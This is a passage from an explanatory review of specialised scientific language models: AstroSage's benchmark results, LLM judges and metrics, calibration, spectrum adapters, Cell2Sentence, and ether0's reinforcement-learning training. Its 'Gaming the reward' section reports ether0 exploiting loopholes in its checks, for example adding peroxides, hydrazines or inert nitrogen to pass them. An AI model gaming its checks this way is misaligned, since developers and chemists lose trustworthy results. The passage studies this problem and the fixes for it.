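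De Haan and colleagues also say that specialisation made the models about 100 times more cost-efficient. This figure is the 6.5-point gain converted into money at the same rate, 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in price. By that calculation, a customer moving up a typical range of models would have to pay about 70 times more (10^(6.5/3.5)) for the same improvement. AstroSage costs no less to run than plain Llama.

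The real advantage may be smaller. A university department usually can't keep its machines as busy as a hosting company with many customers can. Reading an archive uses mostly input tokens, which closed providers sell for much less than output tokens, so a simple average of the two prices overstates what they would charge for this job. The estimate also leaves out training, which took about 211,000 GPU-hours. Assuming, for scale, that a GPU-hour costs a dollar, a group saving $9,000 per pass would have to process the entire archive about 23 times to recover the cost of training.

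### Problems without answer options

Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested the models very differently in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*. The team is based mainly at Oak Ridge but includes Ting and de Haan, who helped build AstroSage, and the study is fairly unflattering to that model.

The 300 questions come from the USA's 2017 to 2026 astronomy olympiads for school students. A model has to write out a solution instead of choosing from options. Many models can't read the figures that come with 96 of the questions, so the main comparison uses the other 204.

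One of them asks about a "gravitational atom", in which gravity alone binds an electron to a neutron and the electron's angular momentum is ħ, the reduced Planck constant. What is its radius? The solver has to set the gravitational force equal to the force needed for a circular orbit, which gives v² = G·mₙ/r. The angular momentum gives v = ħ/(mₑ·r). Combining them gives

r = ħ²/(G·mₙ·mₑ²)

which is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ metres, more than a hundred times the width of the observable universe. The physics is first-year material, and nobody needs to have read a review article to solve it. But one slip in the algebra or in an exponent ruins the answer.

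To avoid grading thousands of such solutions by hand, Lama and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge. It received the question, a reference solution and the model's answer, and scored the answer 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. As a check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the answers from five of the models.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Free response, GPT-5 as judge | Free response, Claude as judge |
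|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | | 0.708 | 0.694 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.7 | 0.654 | 0.669 |
| Gemma 4 31B | | 0.431 | 0.532 |
| AstroSage-70B | 89.0 | 0.333 | 0.363 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.0 | 0.328 | 0.488 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.5 | 0.260 | |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 0.120 | |
| AstroSage-8B | 81.9 | 0.101 | |

The multiple-choice scores are from de Haan and colleagues, who did not test GPT-5.5 or Gemma 4.

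AstroSage-70B still beats its backbone on olympiad problems, but GPT-OSS 120B solves about twice as many as AstroSage, despite trailing it by more than three points on the multiple-choice exam. GPT-OSS is also open-weight, so a laboratory can run it on private data too. The usual reasons for avoiding closed models therefore don't favour AstroSage for problems like these.

### Why recall and problem solving diverge

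General models can also score the same on one test and differently on another. In *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad*, Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five general models the international astronomy olympiad's exams from 2022 to 2025, and two olympiad experts graded the answers by the official rules. On the theory papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 85.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 60.6%. De Haan and colleagues report that both models scored 86.9% on AstroMLab-1.

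In a multiple-choice question, the model only has to recognise the right answer, but in a derivation it has to get every step right. Small differences in reliability at each step therefore become large differences in the final score. On a five-step solution, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes correctly about 33% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes correctly about 77% of the time. As this would predict, Lama and colleagues found that every model they examined by problem length scored lower on medium problems than on short ones, and lower still on long ones. Many of the wrong answers they sampled began with the right physical relation, then stopped short or went wrong in the arithmetic or the units.

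Training on astronomy papers does little for this kind of reliability, because papers rarely show the algebra and predicting their text rewards a model for knowing facts and phrases. Companies now train general models extensively on multi-step problems. AstroSage's fine-tuning also included reasoning examples, but on a much smaller scale.

Lama and colleagues caution against judging specialisation itself by their results. AstroSage and AstroLLaMA are built on Llama models from 2023 and 2024, while GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 are much newer, so the comparison mixes the effect of astronomy training with two years of general progress. The models also differ in size and training data. The team plans to adapt stronger, more recent base models to see what specialisation adds.

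The test conditions may also have slightly hurt AstroSage's performance. The prompt asked for a concise answer with only the essential reasoning and did not include the instruction that turns on AstroSage's optional reasoning mode. But the general models were also limited, since GPT-5.5 had no extra reasoning effort and GPT-OSS 120B ran on its low reasoning setting.

*FrontierMat* (2026) presents a benchmark of materials science research problems and a model adapted from a newer backbone, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B. Adaptation raised the model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best general model on the test, scored 53.7% (95% confidence interval 48.9 to 58.4). So adaptation brought a fairly small open-weight model level with a leading closed one, on problems harder than exam recall. An outside test would be more convincing, though, because the same team built the model and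 the benchmark, and such a team usually has a good idea of what the test will reward.

### Checking the gains

Lama and colleagues compare each specialised model with "the nearest evaluated general baseline". They report a gain of 0.074 for AstroSage-70B, a gain of 0.083 for AstroSage-8B and a loss of 0.037 for AstroLLaMA-3-8B.

The gain for AstroSage-8B is almost certainly misleading. It is measured against an entry called "Llama 3.1 8B", which scored 0.017, lower than Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model an eighth of its size. This entry is probably the base model, since the other Llama entries are labelled "Instruct". AstroSage-8B scored 0.020 lower than Llama 3 8B Instruct, an older model that scored 0.120. The right comparison would be Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not in the results.

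An earlier test did use that baseline. In 2024, de Haan and colleagues wrote fifteen cosmology questions and showed three evaluators answers from AstroSage-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without saying which was which. The evaluators preferred AstroSage's answers 73% of the time. Fifteen questions is very few, and people may prefer an answer for reasons other than correctness, but the result suggests that AstroSage-8B is better at explaining cosmology than at solving olympiad problems.

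AstroSage-70B has a proper baseline, so its gain is more believable. In marks, it scored 68 out of 204 and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 53. To find out how much such scores depend on the choice of questions, Lama and colleagues used a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 204 questions at random from the 204, allowing repeats, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the model's mean score on this draw.
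3. Repeat many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

By a rough calculation, each model's interval extends about 0.06 on each side, so the two intervals overlap slightly. Since both models answered the same questions, resampling the per-question differences between them would be a more sensitive test, and it might well show a real gain. The bootstrap also misses any variation between attempts, because each model answered each question only once.

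The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of questions for some models. With GPT-5 as judge, AstroSage-70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 68 to 67. With Claude as judge, GPT-OSS 20B won by 99.5 to 74. The two judges gave different marks to 80 of GPT-OSS 20B's 204 answers, but to only about 27 of AstroSage's. An LLM judge may favour models from its own family, which is why Lama and colleagues did not let Claude grade its own answers. That bias can't explain this case, because GPT-5 gave OpenAI's own model lower marks than Claude did. Perhaps one judge is more lenient with short or incomplete solutions. Human experts could check this by grading the 80 disputed answers. Until then, the ranking of the middle group is unknown, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B lead under both judges.

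### When word overlap misleads

Before LLM judges became common, researchers often graded free text by comparing its words with a reference answer. Some still do, because the method takes little compute and is repeatable. The best-known measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It calculates the share of one- to four-word sequences in the model's answer that also appear in the reference, and penalises answers that are too short.

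On the olympiad problems, models with higher BLEU scores tended to be worse. Lama and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between each model's average BLEU score and its judged correctness. GPT-5.5, the best model, had a lower BLEU score than the 8-billion-weight Llama, which got almost nothing right. All the BLEU scores were between about 0.011 and 0.022 on a scale that runs to 1, so the differences mostly reflected style. A correct solution that takes another route or uses other symbols can share few four-word runs with the reference, while a wrong one can repeat the reference's phrases up to the line where it makes an error.

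BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, did no better, with a correlation of −0.11. AstroSage-70B scored highest of the fourteen models on it, which makes sense for a model trained to write like an astronomer. A group that graded its specialised model this way would probably have concluded that it beat the general ones. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, correlated at 0.68, so it is somewhat useful for ranking models, but none of these measures shows whether a particular answer is right.

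### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

A scientist can work with a model that is wrong 15% of the time if it flags the doubtful answers. Researchers call a model well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Ting and colleagues tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy on AstroMLab-1 by asking them to give a probability for each of the four options. They took the largest probability as the model's confidence, sorted the answers into bins by confidence and checked what fraction of each bin was correct. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confidence and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. Most models were slightly underconfident, getting more answers right than their probabilities implied.

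Size made a big difference among the open-weight models:

| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.92 (70B) | −0.46 (8B) |
| Qwen 2 | 0.92 (72B) | 0.28 (7B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.92 (27B) | 0.48 (9B) |

Each correlation rests on only about six bins, so the exact values mean little. The pattern is still a problem for groups with one graphics card, because the stated confidence of the small models they can run is close to useless. The models date from 2024, and newer small ones may be better.

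Specialised training can make a model worse in its own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models from the Llama 3.1 8B family understand medical jargon. UltraMedical, the medically fine-tuned model, scored lower than its general counterpart on both tests and was more overconfident about medical terms. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning that put too much weight on the parts of the model that react to jargon, without adding much knowledge. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of AstroSage's confidence.

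### Medicine and chemistry

Medicine has more specialised models to compare than astronomy, and one medical result closely matches the astronomy findings. *MedMeta* (2026) tests how well models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It compares MedGemma, Google's medical model, with Gemma, the general model it is based on. When the models had to rely on memory, LLM judges rated MedGemma's conclusions clearly higher (p = 0.004). When the software supplied relevant source material with the request, neither experts nor LLM judges found a significant difference. The study suggests that a good search system may be a better use of resources than specialised training.

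If the main benefit of training a model on the scientific literature is better recall, a search tool can probably supply much of that benefit for many scientific uses, and it stays current without another training run. Search can fail too, for example by missing the relevant paper, and a small hospital or observatory may want a model that works without it.

*Medmarks* (2026), a large set of medical tests, is more favourable to specialisation. Most of the medical models in it beat the general models they came from on most of the datasets. One of the gains is weak evidence for the same reason as AstroSage-8B's. Baichuan-M2 won 55% of its comparisons and the model it was built on, Qwen 2.5 32B, won 50%, but Baichuan-M2 reasons before answering and that version of Qwen doesn't, so the gain could come entirely from the reasoning.

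In chemistry, whether a specialised model beats a general one can depend on the notation used for molecules. Chemists write molecules as text in several notations, and the most common in these datasets is SMILES, a single line of letters and symbols. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) compares chemistry models with the general models they were built from, using several notations. Given SMILES, the ChemDFM models did far better than Qwen 2.5 14B. Their accuracy at recognising tautomers, which are forms of one compound that readily convert into each other, was about 0.9, compared with 0.26 for Qwen. But they scored near zero when asked to write molecules in two other notations, which a benchmark that used only SMILES would have missed. Another chemistry model, Ether0, did worse than the general model it was built from on almost every task.

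The newest general models also compete with specialised chemistry tools. In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra predicted physical and quantum-chemical properties more accurately than specialised chemical models on five tasks where only 60 measurements were available. General knowledge of chemistry helps a lot when there is so little data. Specialised models may do better when they can be trained on thousands of measurements.

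### A specialised model as an agent

Many scientists now want an agent, a model that works through a task by writing and running code, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Exam scores are weak evidence of this ability. White (2026) tested it in *ASTRA* while evaluating a new system for analysing astronomical data.

The task used measurements of 24 filaments, long threads of gas in which stars form. Each agent had to find how the speed of the gas varies with the filament's mass per unit length, and then say whether gravity holds the filaments together. White ran the task six times with AstroLLaMA-2-7B-chat, the conversational model built on Llama 2. None of the runs finished, and the model never ran any code. It repeated the task or the instructions, and within five turns it produced only empty or repetitive text.

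White takes this only as a sign that one small model is unsuitable for this kind of setup, and says it has no bearing on larger astronomy models, which would not run on the available hardware. The experiment also didn't include plain Llama 2 for comparison. A chat model of that age and size might well have failed even without astronomy training, so the experiment can't show that specialisation caused the failure. Astronomers would want to see AstroSage-70B tested this way.

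General models did much better on the same task, but their physics was unreliable. White ran two leading models as agents a total of twelve times, and most runs found the relation in the data. The twelve runs split evenly on whether gravity holds the filaments together, although the measurements were identical. White gave six of the runs a note with a wrong value for the balance point between gravity and the motion of the gas. All six reports used the wrong value and also included the correct formula, but none mentioned that the two disagreed by a factor of two.

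## Adapting models to spectra, cells and molecules

Most scientific measurements are not text. A telescope records a star's brightness at thousands of wavelengths, and a sequencing machine counts the RNA molecules in a cell. AstroSage's training data included astronomy papers but not the measurements they describe.

The three main ways to adapt a language model to work directly with data are to train a small network that translates the data into the model's internal format, to write the data out as text, and to reward the model for answers that software can check. A group can also skip adaptation and give the data to a general model.

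### What general models can read unaided

Many general models accept images, so an astronomer can show one a plot and ask what it is. In *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models more than 4,100 such problems. Four models were closed (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4) and two were open-weight (Qwen3-235B and Intern-S1-Pro).

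Most of the problems concern active nuclei, which are galaxy centres that shine because gas is falling into a black hole. They can be detected in photographs, radio maps and spectra, so the subject stays roughly the same while the type of data changes. The last column of the table shows the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Problems | Best model | Score (%) | Most common answer (%) |
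|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active nucleus or ordinary galaxy, from a photograph | 557 | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5 | 53.9 |
| Type of radio galaxy, from a sharp radio map | 833 | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6 | 52.3 |
| The same galaxies, from a blurrier map | 833 | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.3 | 52.3 |
| Type of nucleus, from brightness at many wavelengths | 168 | Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| Type of object, from changes in brightness over time | 142 | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3 | 21.1 |
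| Two hydrogen lines present in a spectrum | 700 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.0 | 71.4 |
| Broad lines present in a spectrum | 500 | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.4 | 80.0 |
| Type of galaxy, from the ratios of spectral lines | 400 | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | about 25 |

Some of these scores are misleadingly high. Gemini scored 87.4% on broad lines, but 400 of the 500 spectra have none, and it found only 42% of the 100 that do. Four of the other models found 3% or fewer. On the photographs, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 called every object an ordinary galaxy, although both score about 85% on written astronomy questions.

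Claude's 82.0% on hydrogen lines is doubtful. In a separate experiment on worked examples, Ren and colleagues report 39.6% for the same model on the same question without examples. GPT-5.2 also has two different scores on that question, 75.6% and 57.0%. Gemini's scores are consistent throughout, so the findings about Gemini are more reliable.

Specialised programs did much better on some types of data. Ren and colleagues cite 91.0% for a network trained on radio images, and 94% to 100% for programs that classify objects by how their brightness changes. Those programs were each trained for one task and evaluated on different tests, so the gaps are only approximate.

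The plots were part of the problem. When Ren and colleagues replaced the brightness-over-time plots with tables of the same numbers, Gemini rose from 61.3% to 74.6%, GPT-5.2 gained 13 points and Claude gained 23. Gemini still scored 68.3% after they shuffled the times, so about half of its gain came from having exact values. Gemini did slightly better with the plot than the table when the data showed brightness across wavelengths.

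Better instructions helped too. RR Lyrae stars pulse in less than a day, but a survey telescope may return to them only every few days, so their brightness appears to vary at random. Gemini recognised 33% of them when the prompt explained the physics of each type of object, and 90% when it described the patterns in the data.

An astronomer also read the explanations behind 200 correct answers about spectra and judged 26% of the explanations physically invalid on average. The rates ranged from about 14% for Gemini to 34% for Grok, but with about 33 answers per model and a single reader, the order of the models means little. In one spectrum, from a distant quasar, the expansion of the universe had stretched ultraviolet lines into the visible range and moved the hydrogen lines out of view. Two models correctly answered that the two hydrogen lines were not both there, but they had mistaken a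 carbon line for one of them and noticed only that the other was missing.

The closed models in this test date from 2025, and their successors may read plots better. The adapted models below are strongest on exact numbers, which are still the hard part.

### Translating data into the model's own format

A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers that is 4,096 long in Llama's 8-billion-weight models. It then computes only with vectors, so another program can insert vectors that correspond to no word, and the model will process them as if they were tokens. The small network that produces the inserted vectors is called a projection layer or adapter.

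Kamai, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with the Latents*, built such a system for the spectra of stars. It starts with an encoder, a network that compresses a spectrum into 2,048 numbers. The encoder had already learned from about 5 million spectra taken by LAMOST, a Chinese telescope, to fill in hidden parts of a spectrum and to predict a star's temperature, surface gravity and metallicity (the share of elements heavier than helium). The adapter turns the encoder's numbers into eight vectors, which go in front of the user's question.

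Training has two stages:

| Part | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum encoder | Frozen | Frozen |
| Adapter | Trained for 5 epochs | Frozen |
| Language model | Frozen | Original weights frozen, LoRA corrections trained |

Kamai and colleagues consider it crucial to train the adapter before changing the language model, because the model would otherwise adjust to the meaningless vectors an untrained adapter produces. An adapter of this shape for an 8-billion-weight Llama has about 18 million weights, or 0.2% of the model's total. The whole training ran on four graphics processors, which is within reach of many university departments.

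Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training text from the catalogue values of 40,000 stars. It described each star in at most 50 words, noting, for example, that a star has a temperature of 6,463 kelvin and is slightly hotter than the Sun. The adapted model had to produce the same description from the spectrum alone.

Kamai and colleagues trained models of three sizes and compared the values each model gave with those in the catalogue. The table gives the median error. Gravity and metallicity are base-10 logarithms, so an error of 0.3 means a factor of about two.

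| Model | Temperature (kelvin) | Surface gravity | Metallicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Llama, 1 billion weights | 30.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Adapted Llama, 8 billion | 26.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Adapted Qwen, 32 billion | 23.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Encoder alone | 35.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no adaptation | 357.7 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Gemini was given the full list of wavelengths and brightnesses, a plot and about 40,000 tokens of guidance on reading spectra, but its error in temperature was still more than ten times larger than that of the adapted models. Kamai and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, since Gemini was not given the encoder's output. The adapted models were also trained on values from the same LAMOST software that supplied the correct answers, so any systematic error in that software would make them look more accurate than they are.

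The encoder alone predicts these three properties about as well, so the language model has to add something else to be worth the trouble. Kamai and colleagues looked for this by giving the model a star's radius in the question and asking for its luminosity and mass, which it had not practised. Both follow from textbook formulas. In units of the Sun's values,

L = R² × (T/5,772)⁴

M = R² × 10^(log g − 4.44)

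where log g is the surface gravity as a power of ten. A star with twice the Sun's radius, a temperature of 6,463 kelvin and a log g of 4.04 has a luminosity of about 6.3 and a mass of about 1.6.

The largest adapted model did best, with a median error of 2.5 solar luminosities and 0.38 solar masses. Kamai and colleagues present this as evidence that the model combines the spectrum, the question and its general knowledge of physics, but the errors seem too large for that. An error of 23 kelvin in temperature changes the luminosity in the example by about 1.4%, and an error of 0.03 in gravity changes the mass by about 7%, so the formulas would have given both to within about 0.1. Some of the disagreement may arise because the true values came from a separate catalogue, and bright giant stars push up the average error in luminosity. But most stars in such catalogues are within a factor of two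 of the Sun's mass, so always answering "one solar mass" might have done nearly as well. It would probably be better to have the model estimate the temperature and gravity and pass them to a few lines of code that apply the formulas.

A different experiment gives better evidence that the model uses the spectrum. Kamai and colleagues averaged the encoder's output for giant stars and for dwarfs, then added multiples of the difference between the two averages to the output for a single star. This star was a giant of 4,757 kelvin, which the model put at 4,742 without the change. When they shifted the output towards the dwarfs, the model described a star of 6,672 kelvin on the main sequence, where stars spend most of their lives. When they shifted it the other way, the model described a cooler red giant. The values mostly stayed within the range of real stars, but the model's prose was less reliable.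 It described the dwarf's high metallicity as a sign of old age, although metal-rich stars generally formed later, from gas that earlier stars had enriched.

The choice of encoder mattered far more than the size of the language model. Kamai and colleagues built a second encoder on the same data, with output of the same length and similar accuracy when used alone. With the second encoder, the adapted 8-billion-weight Llama's error in temperature rose from 26.5 to 161.9 kelvin. They suspect that the first encoder worked better because about 60% of its output is practically zero, which keeps opposite properties well separated, but they say the two encoders may differ in other ways. An encoder's own test scores therefore do not predict how well a language model can use it.

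### Writing the data as text

Researchers can turn some data into text without an encoder. Google and Yale University did this with data from single cells in Cell2Sentence-Scale, a family of models released in 2025. The largest has 27 billion weights and is built on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

The data come from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies of each gene in a cell and so shows which genes the cell is using. The result is a list of about 20,000 numbers, most of them zero. Cell2Sentence sorts the genes from most to least active and writes down their names in that order. Suppose a cell has 120 copies from the gene MALAT1, 85 from B2M, 12 from CD3E and 9 from GZMB. Its "sentence" begins:

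MALAT1 B2M CD3E GZMB

Researchers can train an ordinary language model on such sentences, along with text about the tissue, disease or drug involved, by having it predict the next token. The model starts with some information about the genes because its original training data included biology papers, where CD3E appears as a marker of T cells.

Sorting a cell's genes by activity discards the RNA counts, but it also helps correct for machines capturing more RNA from some cells than from others. If every count in a cell doubles, the order stays the same. Much of the lost information can be recovered, because a gene's activity falls roughly in a straight line with its rank when both are on a logarithmic scale. Small differences are still lost, especially among the many genes with only one or two RNA copies, whose order is largely chance.

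The best-known result from the 27-billion-weight model concerns cancer. Cells display fragments of their proteins on surface molecules called MHC class I, where immune cells inspect them. Many tumours display too few fragments for the immune system to notice the tumour. Interferon, a signal that immune cells release, increases the display, but tumours often contain little of it. The researchers therefore looked for a drug that would amplify a weak interferon signal and do little without one.

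The researchers used the model to predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in two settings: tumour samples from patients with some interferon present, and isolated cancer cells with no immune activity. They kept the drugs predicted to work only in the first setting. Between 10% and 30% of these already had some support in the literature, which is weak evidence that the predictions were not random. The rest included silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2.

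The team then tested silmitasertib on human neuroendocrine cells, a cell type that was not in the model's training data. The drug alone did not change the display of MHC class I, and a low dose of interferon alone raised it modestly. The two together increased it by roughly 50%, considerably more than interferon alone. Testing the treatments both separately and together was the right design because the prediction was about the combination.

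The experiment confirms one specific and fairly surprising prediction in a cell type that was new to the model. It leaves several things open:

- The cells were growing in a dish. The experiment does not show that immune cells would kill more tumour cells as a result, in an animal or in a patient.
- A single success says little about the rest of the list. The model's hit rate would be known only if the laboratory tested many of its candidates, including some that it ranked low.
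- A simpler statistical method might have found the same drug in the same data.
- The result does not explain why blocking CK2 has this effect.

Silmitasertib was already in clinical trials against cancer, so the new use the model predicted for it is easier to follow up than a new compound would be.

Writing data as text works well when most of the information is in the measurements' order or structure. It works much less well for a spectrum, which has thousands of precise values, as Gemini's errors on the LAMOST stars suggest. Chemistry is a more natural fit because chemists were already writing molecules as text, in SMILES notation, decades before language models.

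### Rewarding answers that software can check

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good answers. For many scientific problems, nobody has a good answer to show, but a proposed one is easy to check. For example, designing a molecule with a given formula takes some thought, but a computer can check a proposed molecule almost instantly by counting its atoms. In reinforcement learning, the model tries such a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

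FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, trained its chemistry model ether0 from Mistral-Small, a general open-weight model with 24 billion weights. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. They did no continued pretraining on chemistry texts, expecting the model to know plenty of chemistry already and to need practice in applying it to molecules.

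The training set has about 640,000 problems in 18 kinds of task. Every answer is a molecule or a reaction, written in SMILES.

| Task | What the model must do | How the software checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | Propose a molecule with a given formula | Counts the atoms |
| Reaction prediction | Give the main product of a recorded reaction | Compares it with the recorded product |
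| Solubility edit | Change a molecule so that it dissolves better or worse, within set limits | Uses a machine-learning model to predict solubility |
| Retrosynthesis | Propose a one-step reaction that makes a target from purchasable compounds | Looks up the compounds, then uses a machine-learning model to predict the product |
| Multiple choice | Pick the molecule with a given smell, toxicity or other property | Compares it with the measured result |

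The reward is simple. An answer gets 1 if it is in the right format and passes the check, and 0 otherwise. (One group of tasks also gave half marks early in training.) The model makes a small group of attempts at each problem, usually four, and the training software calculates how far each attempt's reward r is above or below the group's average:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

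If one attempt in four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempt gets a normalized reward of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempt and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

A group of four attempts at a problem gives the model no difference to learn from if all four fail or all four succeed. At times this was true of up to 90% of the groups. Narayanan and colleagues therefore kept a list of problems that the model had recently solved on some attempts but not others, and drew part of each batch from it. In a comparison on reaction prediction, the share of useful groups stayed above 40% with the list but fell to nearly 20% without it.

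The full recipe had four steps:

1. The team fine-tuned the model on 14,021 examples of reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 had written and Mistral-Small had shortened. Many ended in wrong answers, since R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks. The aim was only to teach the format and the habit of reasoning first.
2. It trained seven specialists by reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few related ones.
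3. It collected 186,010 correct answers from the specialists' training, with their reasoning, and fine-tuned a single model on them.
4. It trained this model by reinforcement learning on all the tasks together.

The last step took four days on 384 graphics processors, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. That is less than a quarter of the GPU-hours used for AstroSage-70B's continued pretraining, but ether0 is a smaller model, the processors differ, and the figure excludes the specialist models.

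Reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks that it fails completely at first. The release announcement *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment on retrosynthesis in which the model had no examples to imitate and scored zero for about 100 training steps. Then it got a few answers right by chance, and its accuracy began to rise. A model that never succeeded by chance would have nothing to learn from.

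### How ether0 compares

On held-out problems, ether0 beat every general model in the comparison, including Claude and OpenAI's o1, on all the open-answer tasks. It also beat two specialised chemistry models and four human chemists, who could draw molecules on a computer but not look anything up. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, about level with o1's 52.2%.

Ether0 outperformed the Molecular Transformer, a standard program for predicting reactions, with far less task-specific training data. The Molecular Transformer learned from nearly 480,000 reactions and scored 64.1% on ether0's test, while ether0 reached 70% after training on 46,000 reactions. When Narayanan and colleagues retrained the Molecular Transformer on about 60,000 of their own reactions, it never passed 30%. The language model presumably benefits from the chemistry in its original training data. This result is the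 strongest argument for starting from a general model in a field that has tens of thousands of measurements instead of millions.

The comparison with general models is weaker evidence. The test problems are of the same kinds as ether0's training problems, and the same software grades both. For several tasks, that software also rejects molecules with unfamiliar rings or groups of atoms, a rule that ether0 could learn from hundreds of thousands of training problems. The general models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra might well close much of the gap.

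The training behind ether0's gains also weakened its general abilities. It lost Mistral-Small's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions, and according to Narayanan and colleagues it does poorly on standard chemistry exams and struggles with the common names of compounds. This is consistent with the later comparison of molecular notations, in which ether0 did worse than its own backbone on almost every task. It is best used as a component of a larger system, such as FutureHouse's chemistry agent Phoenix, which uses it to design molecules.

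### Gaming the reward

A model trained on a reward learns to do whatever earns the reward, which can differ from what its developers wanted. Early versions of the checks had many loopholes. Narayanan and colleagues found that the model added peroxides, which contain two linked oxygen atoms, to reach the required number of oxygens, and hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogens, to make molecules more soluble. Both satisfied the checks, but peroxides tend to be unstable and hydrazines toxic, so few chemists would want either in a drug.

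Handwritten rules and standard scores of drug quality also had loopholes. The solution that worked was to list every ring and every small group of atoms found in molecules that chemists have made. An answer fails if it contains a ring or group that isn't on the list. This rule is conservative and rejects some good ideas, since a chemist may well want a new ring.

The model then began to overuse nitro groups, which are common in real chemicals but mostly undesirable in drugs. Narayanan and colleagues removed answers containing them from the fine-tuning data and, in the last 50 training steps, gave extra reward for correct answers without nitro groups.

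Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, describes some stranger cases from retrosynthesis in *Automating Science*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. The model added nitrogen gas to its reactions because nitrogen is purchasable and takes no part in the chemistry. It also used acid-base reactions that moved a single atom, which is technically a synthesis but a useless one. White eventually built a large catalogue of purchasable compounds to check the ingredients.

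A remaining weakness in the published version is that it checks retrosynthesis answers with the Molecular Transformer, which got only 64.1% on ether0's reaction test. That program can therefore reward reactions that would fail in a flask and reject ones that would work. It may be more accurate on the retrosynthesis tasks, since the target molecules come from well-established types of reaction. Only laboratory tests could show how many of ether0's proposed syntheses work, and the reported scores do not include any. The solubility tasks have the same limitation, because the model learns to satisfy predicted rather than measured solubility.

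The model's reasoning also became less readable during training, as the reward depended only on the final answer and did not encourage readable reasoning. The model mixed languages, left out parts of molecules and made up words, including "reductamol", which it kept using for the rest of the run. After the team filtered out reasoning with Arabic characters, Cyrillic ones appeared. Removing badly written reasoning from the fine-tuning data improved readability and raised accuracy by a few points. Chemists who reviewed a sample of the final model's reasoning found it generally coherent, but Narayanan and colleagues say that some find it too alien to be useful.

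Visible reasoning improved the answers on most tasks, compared with a version of the model trained to answer directly, but made no clear difference on solubility edits or completing partial molecules.

FutureHouse released ether0's weights, test problems and reward software, and other developers have built on them. *The convergent laboratory* (2026), a paper on AI and automation in chemistry, reports that Nvidia's open-source collection of training environments, NeMo Gym, now offers ether0's tasks. The accompanying software runs on anything from one graphics processor to hundreds of machines. A chemistry group can therefore train a newer base model on the same problems without writing the checks itself, but it would also inherit any loopholes left in those checks.

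## How scientists run these models on public inference engines

A finished model such as AstroSage or ether0 is a folder containing the weights, which take up nearly all the space, and a few small files that describe the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) and list the tokens. Nearly all scientific groups run the model on a public inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or Ollama, instead of writing their own.

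### From a request to an answer

A request usually reaches the engine as a list of messages, for example a general instruction followed by a question. The engine then does the following:

1. It applies the chat template, which joins the messages into one text and inserts markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends.
2. It splits the text into tokens.
3. It runs all these tokens through the model together and gets the probabilities for the first token of the answer. This is the prompt phase, or prefill.
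4. It picks a token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.
5. It runs the new token through the model to get the next set of probabilities, and repeats steps 4 and 5 until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

The template often causes problems. An instruct model learns one set of markers during fine-tuning. If the engine uses another, the model still answers, but usually less well, and the user gets no warning. Engines can also differ in how they apply a template. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) applied the template themselves before sending each request when they compared several engines in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. A group that publishes an adapted model should also publish its template.

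Steps 3 and 5 are where the engine does most of its work. In every layer, the model calculates three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all the tokens before it, turns the matches into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to average the values:

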